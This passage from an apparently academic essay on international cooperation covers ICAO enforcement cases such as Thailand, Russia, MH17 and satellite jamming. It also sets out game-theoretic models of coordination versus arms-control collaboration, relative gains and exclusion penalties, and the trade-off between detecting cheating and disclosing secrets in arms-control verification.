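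States follow the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) largely because other governments penalize those that fall short. Cuéllar writes in *Past as Prologue* that ICAO cannot sanction members that fail to comply, and that threats from other states help to enforce its standards. Since the early 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has judged whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO standards. Airlines from a country it places in Category 2 may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006 and has at times banned every airline from a country.

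This happened to Thailand in 2015. After a poor ICAO audit in January, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a significant safety concern in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. The Thai government set up a new regulator and had it recertify the country's international airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

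Exclusion of this sort requires no vote of ICAO's members and no proof of bad intent, but it works only on governments that want access. A poor country whose airlines fly mostly at home loses little if they cannot fly to New York or Frankfurt. Large powers can also decide to accept exclusion. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept hundreds of aircraft that its airlines had leased from foreign owners and registered them in Russia while they were still registered abroad, which broke the convention's rule of one registration per aircraft. The FAA moved Russia to Category 2 and the European Union banned 21 of its airlines on safety grounds, but Russia kept the aircraft. Ozgur (2019) suggests that pressure could come instead from national courts applying the global safety standards themselves, though courts may not help much in a country that has decided to break the rules.

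### Where the rules meet armed force

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In May 1984 ICAO's members unanimously adopted Article 3 bis, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It came into force only in 1998, once enough members had ratified it.

States continued to shoot down airliners. An American warship destroyed an Iranian one in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iran shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020, killing 176. But governments now explain these shootings differently. In 1983 the Soviet Union defended shooting down an airliner as a response to a spy flight. The United States called the 1988 shooting a mistake and later paid compensation, and Iran also called the 2020 shooting a mistake. By Krasner's test, a state damages a norm less when it says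 it made a mistake than when it claims it had a right to act as it did.

The ICAO Council first decided the merits of a dispute between member states in the case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 (ICAO, 2025). A missile brought the aircraft down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A Dutch-led investigation concluded in 2016 that the missile system had come from Russia and had fired from separatist-held territory, AP reports; Russia denies any involvement. Australia and the Netherlands brought the dispute to the Council in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations (ICAO, 2025), and on 30 June it adopted its reasoned decision.

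Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia disputes the evidence, the standard of proof and the attribution of the attack to it, but its main argument is that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict. Article 89 does preserve the freedom of action of states at war. If the court accepts Russia's reading, Article 3 bis would not apply during armed conflict, when airliners are most likely to be hit by missiles, and this would weaken the norm far more than Russia's denial has.

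Under the convention, the appeal also suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. The court took two years to rule on the previous appeals from the Council, which concerned the blockade of Qatar. If Russia lost and still refused to comply, the Assembly, where all members sit, would have to suspend Russia's vote. Cuéllar's statement that ICAO has no power to sanction members is therefore slightly too strong, but the penalty is mild, and before MH17 ICAO had never decided a dispute to which it could apply.

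Members have also used their votes to punish Russia. In the 2022 election, Russia lost its seat on the Council, which sets the world's aviation standards. In September 2025, 87 governments voted to return it to the Council, six short of the 93 votes it needed, according to Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. The Assembly then rejected a Russian delegate's call for a new vote. Despite the article's title, Russia never left ICAO and remains a member with the same obligations as before.

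Interference with satellite navigation tests the regime more slowly. Airliners rely partly on satellite signals to find their position, and these signals are so faint that a ground transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Crews have other ways to navigate, so interference has rarely led directly to a crash, but it removes a safeguard from many flights at once.

The ICAO Council has complained to North Korea about interference since 2012. ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) lists further decisions in 2016, 2024 and March 2025, and records that the latest interference near Seoul had continued since 2 October 2024. On 6 May 2025 the Council's president wrote to the North Korean minister asking for a report within thirty days, but the deadline passed without a reply. On 13 June the Council agreed to report the matter to the Assembly as an infraction of the convention, which is about the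 strongest formal step it can take by itself.

At the same meeting, six northern European states complained that interference from Russia had affected flights from Warsaw to Helsinki. The Council urged Russia to prevent a recurrence, gave it thirty days to report, and postponed deciding whether this was also an infraction. Russia denies the charge. The Council also noted that Belarus, Russia and North Korea had sent no information on how they were dealing with the infractions the Assembly found against each of them in 2022.

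North Korea has few international flights to lose, and airlines can hardly avoid Seoul to punish North Korea. Russia has more to lose, but Western governments had already closed their airspace to its airlines in 2022, so they had little access left to withdraw. Both countries probably also regard jamming as a defence against drones and guided weapons, which makes it a military matter to them even when an airliner loses its signal.

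## How do the incentives to cheat differ between the two kinds of regime?

Members of postal and aviation regimes have little reason to break the main rules, while arms agreements have to restrain governments that do have a reason. A pilot who ignores the agreed radio frequency endangers his own aircraft first, but a government that secretly builds missiles beyond a treaty limit gains an advantage, at least until another government notices. This difference may explain why postal and aviation regimes work better than arms control.

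The political scientist Arthur Stein worked out this distinction in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), which later became a chapter of Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

### Two small games

Suppose states A and B must each choose a radio frequency for aircraft that cross their border. A already owns equipment for frequency 1 and B for frequency 2. Higher scores are better.

| | B uses frequency 1 | B uses frequency 2 |
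|---|---|---|
| **A uses frequency 1** | A 3, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |
| **A uses frequency 2** | A 0, B 0 | A 2, B 3 |

The two states face a coordination problem because each wants to match the other. If both use frequency 1, B would prefer that they both switch, but if B switches alone, its score falls from 2 to 0.

Now suppose that A and B have agreed to limit their missiles.

| | B keeps the limit | B arms |
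|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A arms** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A scores more by arming, whatever B does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if B keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if B arms. B faces the same choice, so both arm and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by keeping the limit. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collaboration problem.

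Stein argues that the two problems call for different regimes. In a coordination regime, a state that breaks the rule hurts itself at once, even if nobody punishes it, so cheating in secret makes no sense. A dissatisfied state instead breaks the rule openly, or threatens to, to push the others towards a rule it likes better, much as the United States did when it gave notice to the postal union in 2018. A collaboration regime has to define cheating precisely and give each side a way to spot it quickly. Stein's example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s.

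His example of coordination in aviation is ICAO's language rule, which requires flight control centres to have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't speak the local language. A Mexican pilot may still speak Spanish to a controller in Madrid, and a French pilot who never leaves French airspace needs only French. The rule needs little policing because pilots and controllers both have a strong interest in understanding each other.

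However, this distinction does not exactly match the one between functional and security regimes. Stein counts tariffs and overfishing as collaboration problems, and notes that the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the world coffee market, had extensive enforcement provisions. Aviation safety also involves a collaboration problem, because a government that hires too few inspectors saves money while passengers from many countries bear part of the risk. That is a good reason for ICAO to audit governments on safety but not on whether their pilots use the right frequency.

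A problem can also change from one type to the other. For decades, international meetings assigned parts of the radio spectrum to particular uses, and countries claimed and registered free frequencies within them. This worked while there were enough frequencies. As more states became independent and the bands filled up, some newcomers faced having no frequency. They now had a reason to break the rule, because they preferred broadcasting over another station, in the hope that it would give up, to not broadcasting. They also called for a planned allocation to replace the old system.

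### The fight over whose rule wins

States that need to coordinate can still have conflicting interests. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticises treating every cooperation problem as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that coordination has quite different properties. In the frequency table, for example, A and B both want a common rule, but each wants its own, and the loser scores a point less than the winner for as long as the rule lasts.

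Stein compares this to two cars that reach a crossroads together. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would prevent collisions, and so would a rule that the car on the right goes first. Under the first rule the Volkswagen driver always waits, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". The postal union's dispute over terminal dues was of this sort.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting cooperation problems into two types. Governments that want an arms treaty must agree on one of many possible limits before anyone can cheat on it. Almost every agreement therefore involves a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem.

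His model shows how the two interact. Two states can choose between two deals. The first state values them at x and y, with x the larger, and the second values them at 1−x and 1−y, so it prefers the other one. Each holds out until one gives way. If they do not settle immediately, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. Take x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and costs of 0.5 each. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year the expected delay is 2.5 years, and at 5 per cent it is 5 years. More patient governments hold out longer because they care more about the many years in which the better deal would pay off. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as the next calculation shows, but harder to reach.

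Fearon also points out that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect the other side to break. The arms treaties that exist therefore probably come from the cases where cheating was easiest to control, so their record understates the general problem of cheating.

Fearon is right that most agreements involve both problems, but the proportions are very different, so Stein's distinction still holds as a difference of degree. Fearon names air traffic control guidelines as one of the few kinds of agreement that largely enforce themselves.

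### When does restraint last?

A and B both arm if they play the missile game only once, but if they expect to play it repeatedly, the threat of future retaliation can keep both within the limit. A short calculation with invented scores illustrates when this works. It assumes two identical states, the same scores in every round, no known last round, and a simple form of retaliation in which both sides arm for good after one detected breach.

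In the table, the score for cheating alone (T) is 5, the score for joint restraint (R) is 3 and the score for joint arming (P) is 1. The weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one is d. If d is 0.9, a gain in the next round counts for 90 per cent as much as the same gain now. A government has a lower d if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

A state that keeps the limit for ever receives

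R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A state that cheats receives T once and P from then on:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d)

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the scores in the table, d must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. A government that values next year at least half as much as this year will keep the agreement.

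Two changes bring the model closer to military affairs. First, the other side may need k rounds to discover the breach. The cheater then collects T in each of those rounds, and dᵏ replaces d in the condition. Second, a successful breach may settle the contest, for example by allowing an attack that the victim cannot answer. If the breach does so with probability q, and the winner then receives T forever, d(1 − q) replaces d.

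| Delay before discovery | Chance that cheating is decisive | Lowest d at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 rounds | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 round | 25% | 0.67 |
| 4 rounds | 25% | 0.90 |
| 1 round | 50% | None below 1 |

In the last row, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation, because threatening to retaliate later does little to deter a state that has an even chance of making retaliation impossible. In the frequency game, even a government that cared nothing about the future would comply, because a state that leaves the common frequency loses in the same round.

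Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, and adds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce. If one state scores only 2 from joint restraint, it needs a d of 0.75 instead of 0.5. In arms control, both sides may therefore be able to accept limits that at least one of them will not want to keep.

The model omits false alarms, but a real government might mistake a permitted test for a breach and end a sound agreement by retaliating. Stein doubts that repetition helps much in security affairs. States can disappear, so a government cannot count on an endless series of rounds, and the stakes are often so high that fear alone leads it to arm.

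### Why misplaced trust costs more in security

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a ranking that closely resembles the missile table, from a memo in the 1903 papers of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence. The memo ranked the possible results of British and Russian railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would still be better off than if only Russia had built. The memo recommended building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

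In what Jervis calls the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. The two governments could have distrusted each other even if neither had wanted a war.

Sometimes states fail to cooperate only because they don't trust each other. In the stag hunt, a game that Jervis takes from Rousseau, every hunter likes venison best, but a hunter who expects someone else to run after a rabbit will chase one himself. Mutual disarmament may fail in the same way even when it is every state's first choice.

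Jervis argues that the fear of exploitation drives this more than anything else. The formula for d leaves out that fear because it assumes each side knows the other will keep the limit as long as its partner does. In practice, A may suspect that B will arm whatever A does. If d is 0.8 and B is reliable, A does 6 points better over the long run by keeping the limit than by cheating (15 against 9). If B is unreliable, A loses 1 point by keeping the limit in the first round, and then arms. Keeping the limit is therefore worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance that B is reliable. But if a single round of misplaced trust could mean conquest, with a score of −20 instead of 0, A needs to be about 78 per cent sure.

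American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how dangerous a temporary Soviet lead would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive one. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

Jervis argues that conditions for arms control are best when a state loses little if the other side cheats but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses. He thinks this is roughly the case when defence is easier than attack, or when neither side can protect itself from the other's retaliation. Large nuclear arsenals may therefore make modest cheating less dangerous. That would help explain why the United States and Russia stayed close to New START's limits after inspections stopped, since a few dozen extra warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation.

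In his 1982 article on security regimes, Jervis set out four conditions for creating one:

- The great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself.
- Each must believe that the others share this preference.
- None may think that expansion is the best way to become secure.
- All must regard war, and the pursuit of security alone, as costly.

The Concert of Europe met the conditions for cooperation fairly well after 1815, when the great powers had just fought a ruinous series of wars, but they still disagreed about the terms. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it wanted a tight system that regulated most disputes. Britain wanted a looser one because it was an island with a stable government and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Governments asked for more control when a misjudgment would do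 them more harm.

States cooperate extensively on economic matters without a world government, so Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, argues that anarchy alone cannot explain the trouble with arms control. He points instead to the greater harm that betrayal does in military affairs, the difficulty of monitoring, and the tendency of governments to see security as a contest that only one side can win. He thinks Jervis's best situation is more common in economic affairs. If a trading partner secretly subsidises its steel, a government can usually discover the subsidy, raise a tariff and recover.

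Lipson finds exceptions to this contrast mainly in monetary affairs. The most notable was the American decision of 15 August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold. Economic cheating can also be hard to see. One of the main achievements of the Tokyo round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979, was to make non-tariff trade barriers more visible to foreign producers. Monitoring had to improve in economic affairs too, but governments could improve it without opening their missile bases to one another.

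### Relative gains

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own gains. Joseph Grieco and other realists, who see world politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, argue that states also care about relative gains, so a government may turn down a profitable agreement if its rival would profit more. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debate this claim in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993).

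Suppose each state in the two tables subtracts half its rival's score from its own. In the frequency game, B still prefers A's frequency to no common frequency, by 0.5 to 0. In the missile game, the lowest d at which restraint lasts rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. If each state subtracts all of its rival's score, so that only the difference counts, that minimum reaches 1 and restraint becomes impossible. B would then also refuse A's frequency, because it would prefer no agreement to a safe flight that leaves it a point behind, though few governments treat air traffic this way.

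Snidal replied to the realists that relative gains matter a great deal when only two states are involved, and much less when there are more. Suppose a postal agreement would earn A 2 points and B 3. If B is A's only rival, A can avoid falling a point behind by refusing. But if A also competes with C, refusing leaves it 2 points worse off relative to C than accepting would. In a regime with 192 members, a government that rejected every deal in which another member gained more would fall behind nearly all of them.

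In Robert Powell's model, states care about relative gains when a rival could turn today's larger gain into military force and use it against them later. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, an unequal agreement is dangerous and cooperation breaks down. The same states can accept the same agreement when those losses are too high for war to be worth considering.

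Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. His first objection has some force for nuclear weapons. Although there are more than 190 states, the United States and Russia own most of the warheads, so a treaty on warhead numbers can still be close to a two-player game. His case is much weaker for mail, where there are many players and the profits from small packets do not fund armies.

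*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) questions whether the contrast between absolute and relative gains is useful. It cites the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, so the division was a relative loss for India, even if goodwill followed. This is a good reason not to treat relative gains as peculiar to arms control, since any division of something fixed gives one side more and the other less. But it leaves open Powell's question of whether the side with more can use its advantage to attack.

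### Exclusion as a penalty

Another advantage of functional regimes is that members can often punish a rule-breaker by excluding it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes this as a common way of enforcing international law without force. When the postal union suspends a member's rights, the other members no longer have to deliver mail to or from that country, even if it never harmed them.

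Exclusion from a large network harms the excluded country far more than it harms each remaining member. If the other 191 postal members all cut off one country, each of them loses one route, while the excluded country loses all 191. Aviation regulators partially exclude a country when they restrict its airlines.

If the members of the missile agreement could impose a penalty of this kind, worth 4 points a round, on anyone they caught cheating, the lowest d at which restraint lasts would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Restraint would also become possible when cheating has a 50 per cent chance of being decisive, provided d is at least 0.5.

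Arms limits usually have no such penalty because the benefit they provide is the other side's restraint. A state can withdraw that benefit only by building weapons, which costs money and brings back the arms race the agreement was meant to prevent. In the table, the state that retaliates drops from 3 points a round to 1, as does the cheat. Retaliation is also hard to confine to the cheat. If ten states have agreed on a limit and one breaks it, a state that rearms in reply also threatens the eight others that complied.

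Exclusion has limits even where it is available. Hathaway and Shapiro note that it works only if members can detect the violation and the rule-breaker wants something from the group. Myanmar under military rule had so few ties left that other states had little more to withdraw. Exclusion also works badly against powerful states, because everyone else loses more by cutting them off. When Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, the World Trade Organization allowed it to suspend obligations worth 21 million dollars a year. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. It bought 58 per cent of its imports from the United States and had far more to lose from a quarrel.

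Governments can sometimes build exclusion into a regime that would otherwise lack it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which benefits every country whether or not it has joined. The protocol therefore bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and the group can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks its obligations. *Earth stewardship* credits part of the protocol's success to the threat of trade limits. Such a rule can turn a collaboration problem into something closer to coordination, because once most countries have joined, staying out means losing access to their markets.

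The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons has a weaker version of this. Countries that accept inspection can receive technical help with peaceful nuclear energy from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withdraw that help if they break their agreements. The agency's board suspended all technical assistance to North Korea on 10 June 1994. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so losing the assistance was not enough to stop the program.

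## Can states check compliance without exposing their own secrets?

If two rivals let each other's inspectors go anywhere, neither could cheat on an arms agreement for long. States almost never agree to this, because inspectors who can find a forbidden missile can also learn where the permitted ones are and how to destroy them.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Violations can be hard to find with the monitoring that the agreement allows (the detection problem), and that monitoring can reveal military or commercial secrets outside the agreement's scope (the disclosure problem). Giving inspectors more access usually helps them find violations but increases the risk of exposing secrets.

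### The window between too little access and too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. State A wants to know whether state B is secretly arming. B can let inspectors in or leave A to rely on satellites and spies. A deal needs enough transparency for A to catch B cheating, but not so much that A would do better to use what it learns to attack B than to keep the deal.

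A simplified version with invented numbers shows both limits. As in the missile game, each side scores 3 points a year under the agreement and 1 point a year if both arm, and a point next year is worth 90 per cent of a point now. If B cheats, it scores 12 that year, 9 more than it gets for complying. If A catches B, both arm from then on, and B loses 2 points in every later year, a loss worth 18 points today. B no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection times 18 reaches 9, so A needs at least a 50 per cent chance of catching B.

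The upper limit on inspections depends on how much they would help A attack B. Keeping the agreement for good is worth 30 points to A. Suppose that with only satellites and spies, A has a 20 per cent chance of catching B cheating, and attacking B would be worth 20 points. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they also make an attack more valuable by showing A where to aim. Once an attack is worth more than 30 points, B can no longer trust A to keep the agreement.

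| Points that each extra 10 per cent of detection adds to the value of attacking | Highest chance of detection that is safe for B | Range in which a deal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% to 70% |
| 5 | 40% | None |

In the last row, no level of inspection works for both states. A needs a 50 per cent chance of catching B cheating, but B can safely allow only enough inspection to give A a 40 per cent chance. Better satellites could still make a deal possible. If they alone gave A a 50 per cent chance, B would not have to admit any inspectors.

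In the full model, B can also expel the inspectors before it starts to arm, so a deal has to be worth more to B than expelling them and arming. Coe and Vaynman find that without the disclosure problem, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result depends on A noticing before B has gained much. In the example above, a cheating state keeps a full year's gain, and if that gain were more than 18 points, even certain detection would not deter it.

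How easily a state can show compliance without exposing other secrets depends on what inspectors have to visit and what else is there. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Production needs a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Building the weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reflected this difference by providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

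### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 war, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Outside intelligence was not enough. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme from the United States before the war, and afterwards concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

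Saddam had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide, because the United States was trying to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on work by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also handled Saddam's personal security. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

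A neutral inspectorate should ease the disclosure problem, since it can report whether a state has complied and keep everything else confidential. For this to work, the inspected state has to believe that its enemies haven't infiltrated the inspectorate. The arrangement failed with UNSCOM, which Iraq's enemies had infiltrated.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the disclosure problem Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war goes too far, because a government that already wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade. Fear for the regime also cannot explain all of the obstruction, since Iraq did have programmes to hide for several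 years after 1991.

### Battleships, bombers and bare cupboards

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had no inspections, because the governments saw no need for them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one "from one source or another", and French officials agreed that nobody could start building a warship without the world knowing. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered much.

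Aircraft were harder, because a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials thought this had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing in Britain's 1925 Locarno promise to defend it against a German attack. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

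British secrecy was therefore another reason for the failure of the French air plan of 1932, which included permanent inspections. It was probably not the main reason, because no inspection system would have settled the disputes over German equality and an international air force.

### The factory gate at the end of the Cold War

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. In 1951 the CIA studied a proposed census of both sides' forces and concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would raise "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal made a similar point. For most of the Cold War the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman note that some of the American requests were insincere, because officials proposed inspections they would not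 have accepted themselves and expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

In the 1980s this tactic nearly backfired. The two governments were negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States proposed inspections at any time and place. As a deal came closer, American officials had to consider that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights in the United States. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it could have let the Soviets into a cereal factory, and the CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

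One Soviet plant was particularly difficult because it made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two looked alike from outside and had identical first stages. American experts designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister. It could show that a missile was not an SS-20 without revealing the design of the SS-25. The Soviets remained wary, and later complained that the machine's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

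Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about forces in Europe, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him, judging that inspections could embarrass the army without weakening the country. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987.

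These three bodies of evidence cover very different weapons and governments, so the trade-off is probably common. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in question account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending an acceptable form of inspection would have prevented. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can blame verification, so their stated objections are weaker evidence than private records such as the Admiralty's.

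### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman's model does not predict which weapons will have a wide window. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to predict this from the technology. Almost all military technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so they look for differences in how technologies are dual-use.

The detection problem depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the military uses of a technology from its civilian uses. They judge it by four attributes:

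- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas many biological agents have both peaceful and military uses and are microscopic.
- **Development.** The equipment and production methods for the two uses may overlap or diverge.
- **Deployment.** The armed forces may keep the technology in different places from civilian users, or operate it differently.
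- **Conversion speed.** The longer a state needs to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how bad the disclosure problem is. Integration depends on how many different uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs, since cheap technologies spread further. Inspectors who visit a drone factory may learn about many other drones and about products that share their parts, whereas inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little about tanks or fighter aircraft.

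Combining the two gives four zones.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspection and can usually afford it. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspection and cannot afford it. Examples: anti-satellite weapons, drones since 2006 |

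**Long-range missiles** entered the permissive zone around 1970. In 1962 American intelligence could find the main Soviet space facilities but reported that the civilian and military programmes shared boosters and launch sites. Because of this overlap, the United States wanted to inspect both programmes when it proposed a missile freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first SALT agreement followed in 1972.

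Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate credited the improvement to physical differences between the rockets. The disagreement is less sharp than it seems, partly because Vaynman worked on both studies and partly because satellites are only useful if the things they photograph look different. Still, SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them, which the freeze would have limited.

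Civilian and military uses of **nuclear technology** are much harder to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from the nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

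**Warships and military aircraft**, by contrast, are recognisable but so widespread that inspectors would also see a great deal else. The naval treaties avoided this problem by having no inspections. Aircraft are smaller and easier to hide than ships, so the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but limited when and where they could take place.

**Anti-satellite weapons** are the main example of the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American officials were confident that they could spot a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs without providing for verification. During the 1970s satellites became part of ordinary military operations and then of commerce. After the Apollo Moon landings, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, which made it routine for one craft to approach and dock with another, an ability that can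 be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures involved in inspection could create "an unacceptable risk". Reagan also wanted to develop missile defences, so his administration may have had other reasons to be pessimistic. But officials in the Carter administration, which had wanted a ban, had also privately called verification extremely difficult in 1977.

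### How well do the zones fit the record?

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 technologies that met their definition of a modern weapon or weapon platform. Five of these changed zone over time, which gives 29 episodes. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

| Zone | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate | Neutral |
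|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The score of 23 to nil is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe coded the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them, knowing how the talks had ended. They published a codebook and case studies, which let others check their judgements but don't make those judgements independent. Some of the codes are also generous. The failure to limit early rockets and the success of nuclear inspection both count as strong support for the same prediction, that prospects are "modest" when uses are hard to tell apart but integration is low. The absence of any agreement on motor vehicles also counts as strong support, although Vaynman and Volpe mention no attempt to reach one in their results.

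Biological weapons since 1953 are the moderate case, because states signed a ban but without verification. Chemical weapons get the same codes for distinguishability and integration, yet they sit in a different zone and have an inspectorate. For these two, at least, the prediction does not follow from the codes alone. To their credit, Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, which would have filled the dead zone with technologies that nobody had much reason to limit.

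The technologies that changed zone are the most persuasive part of the study. Governments failed to limit rockets at first, then succeeded as the rockets became easier to tell apart. With space weapons, they succeeded first and failed later. The dividing dates could have been chosen to suit the outcomes. But in June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile treaty while making no progress on anti-satellite weapons, and in 1987 they agreed on INF inspections while another round of anti-satellite talks was under way. Relations between the two countries cannot explain why only one of two simultaneous negotiations succeeded.

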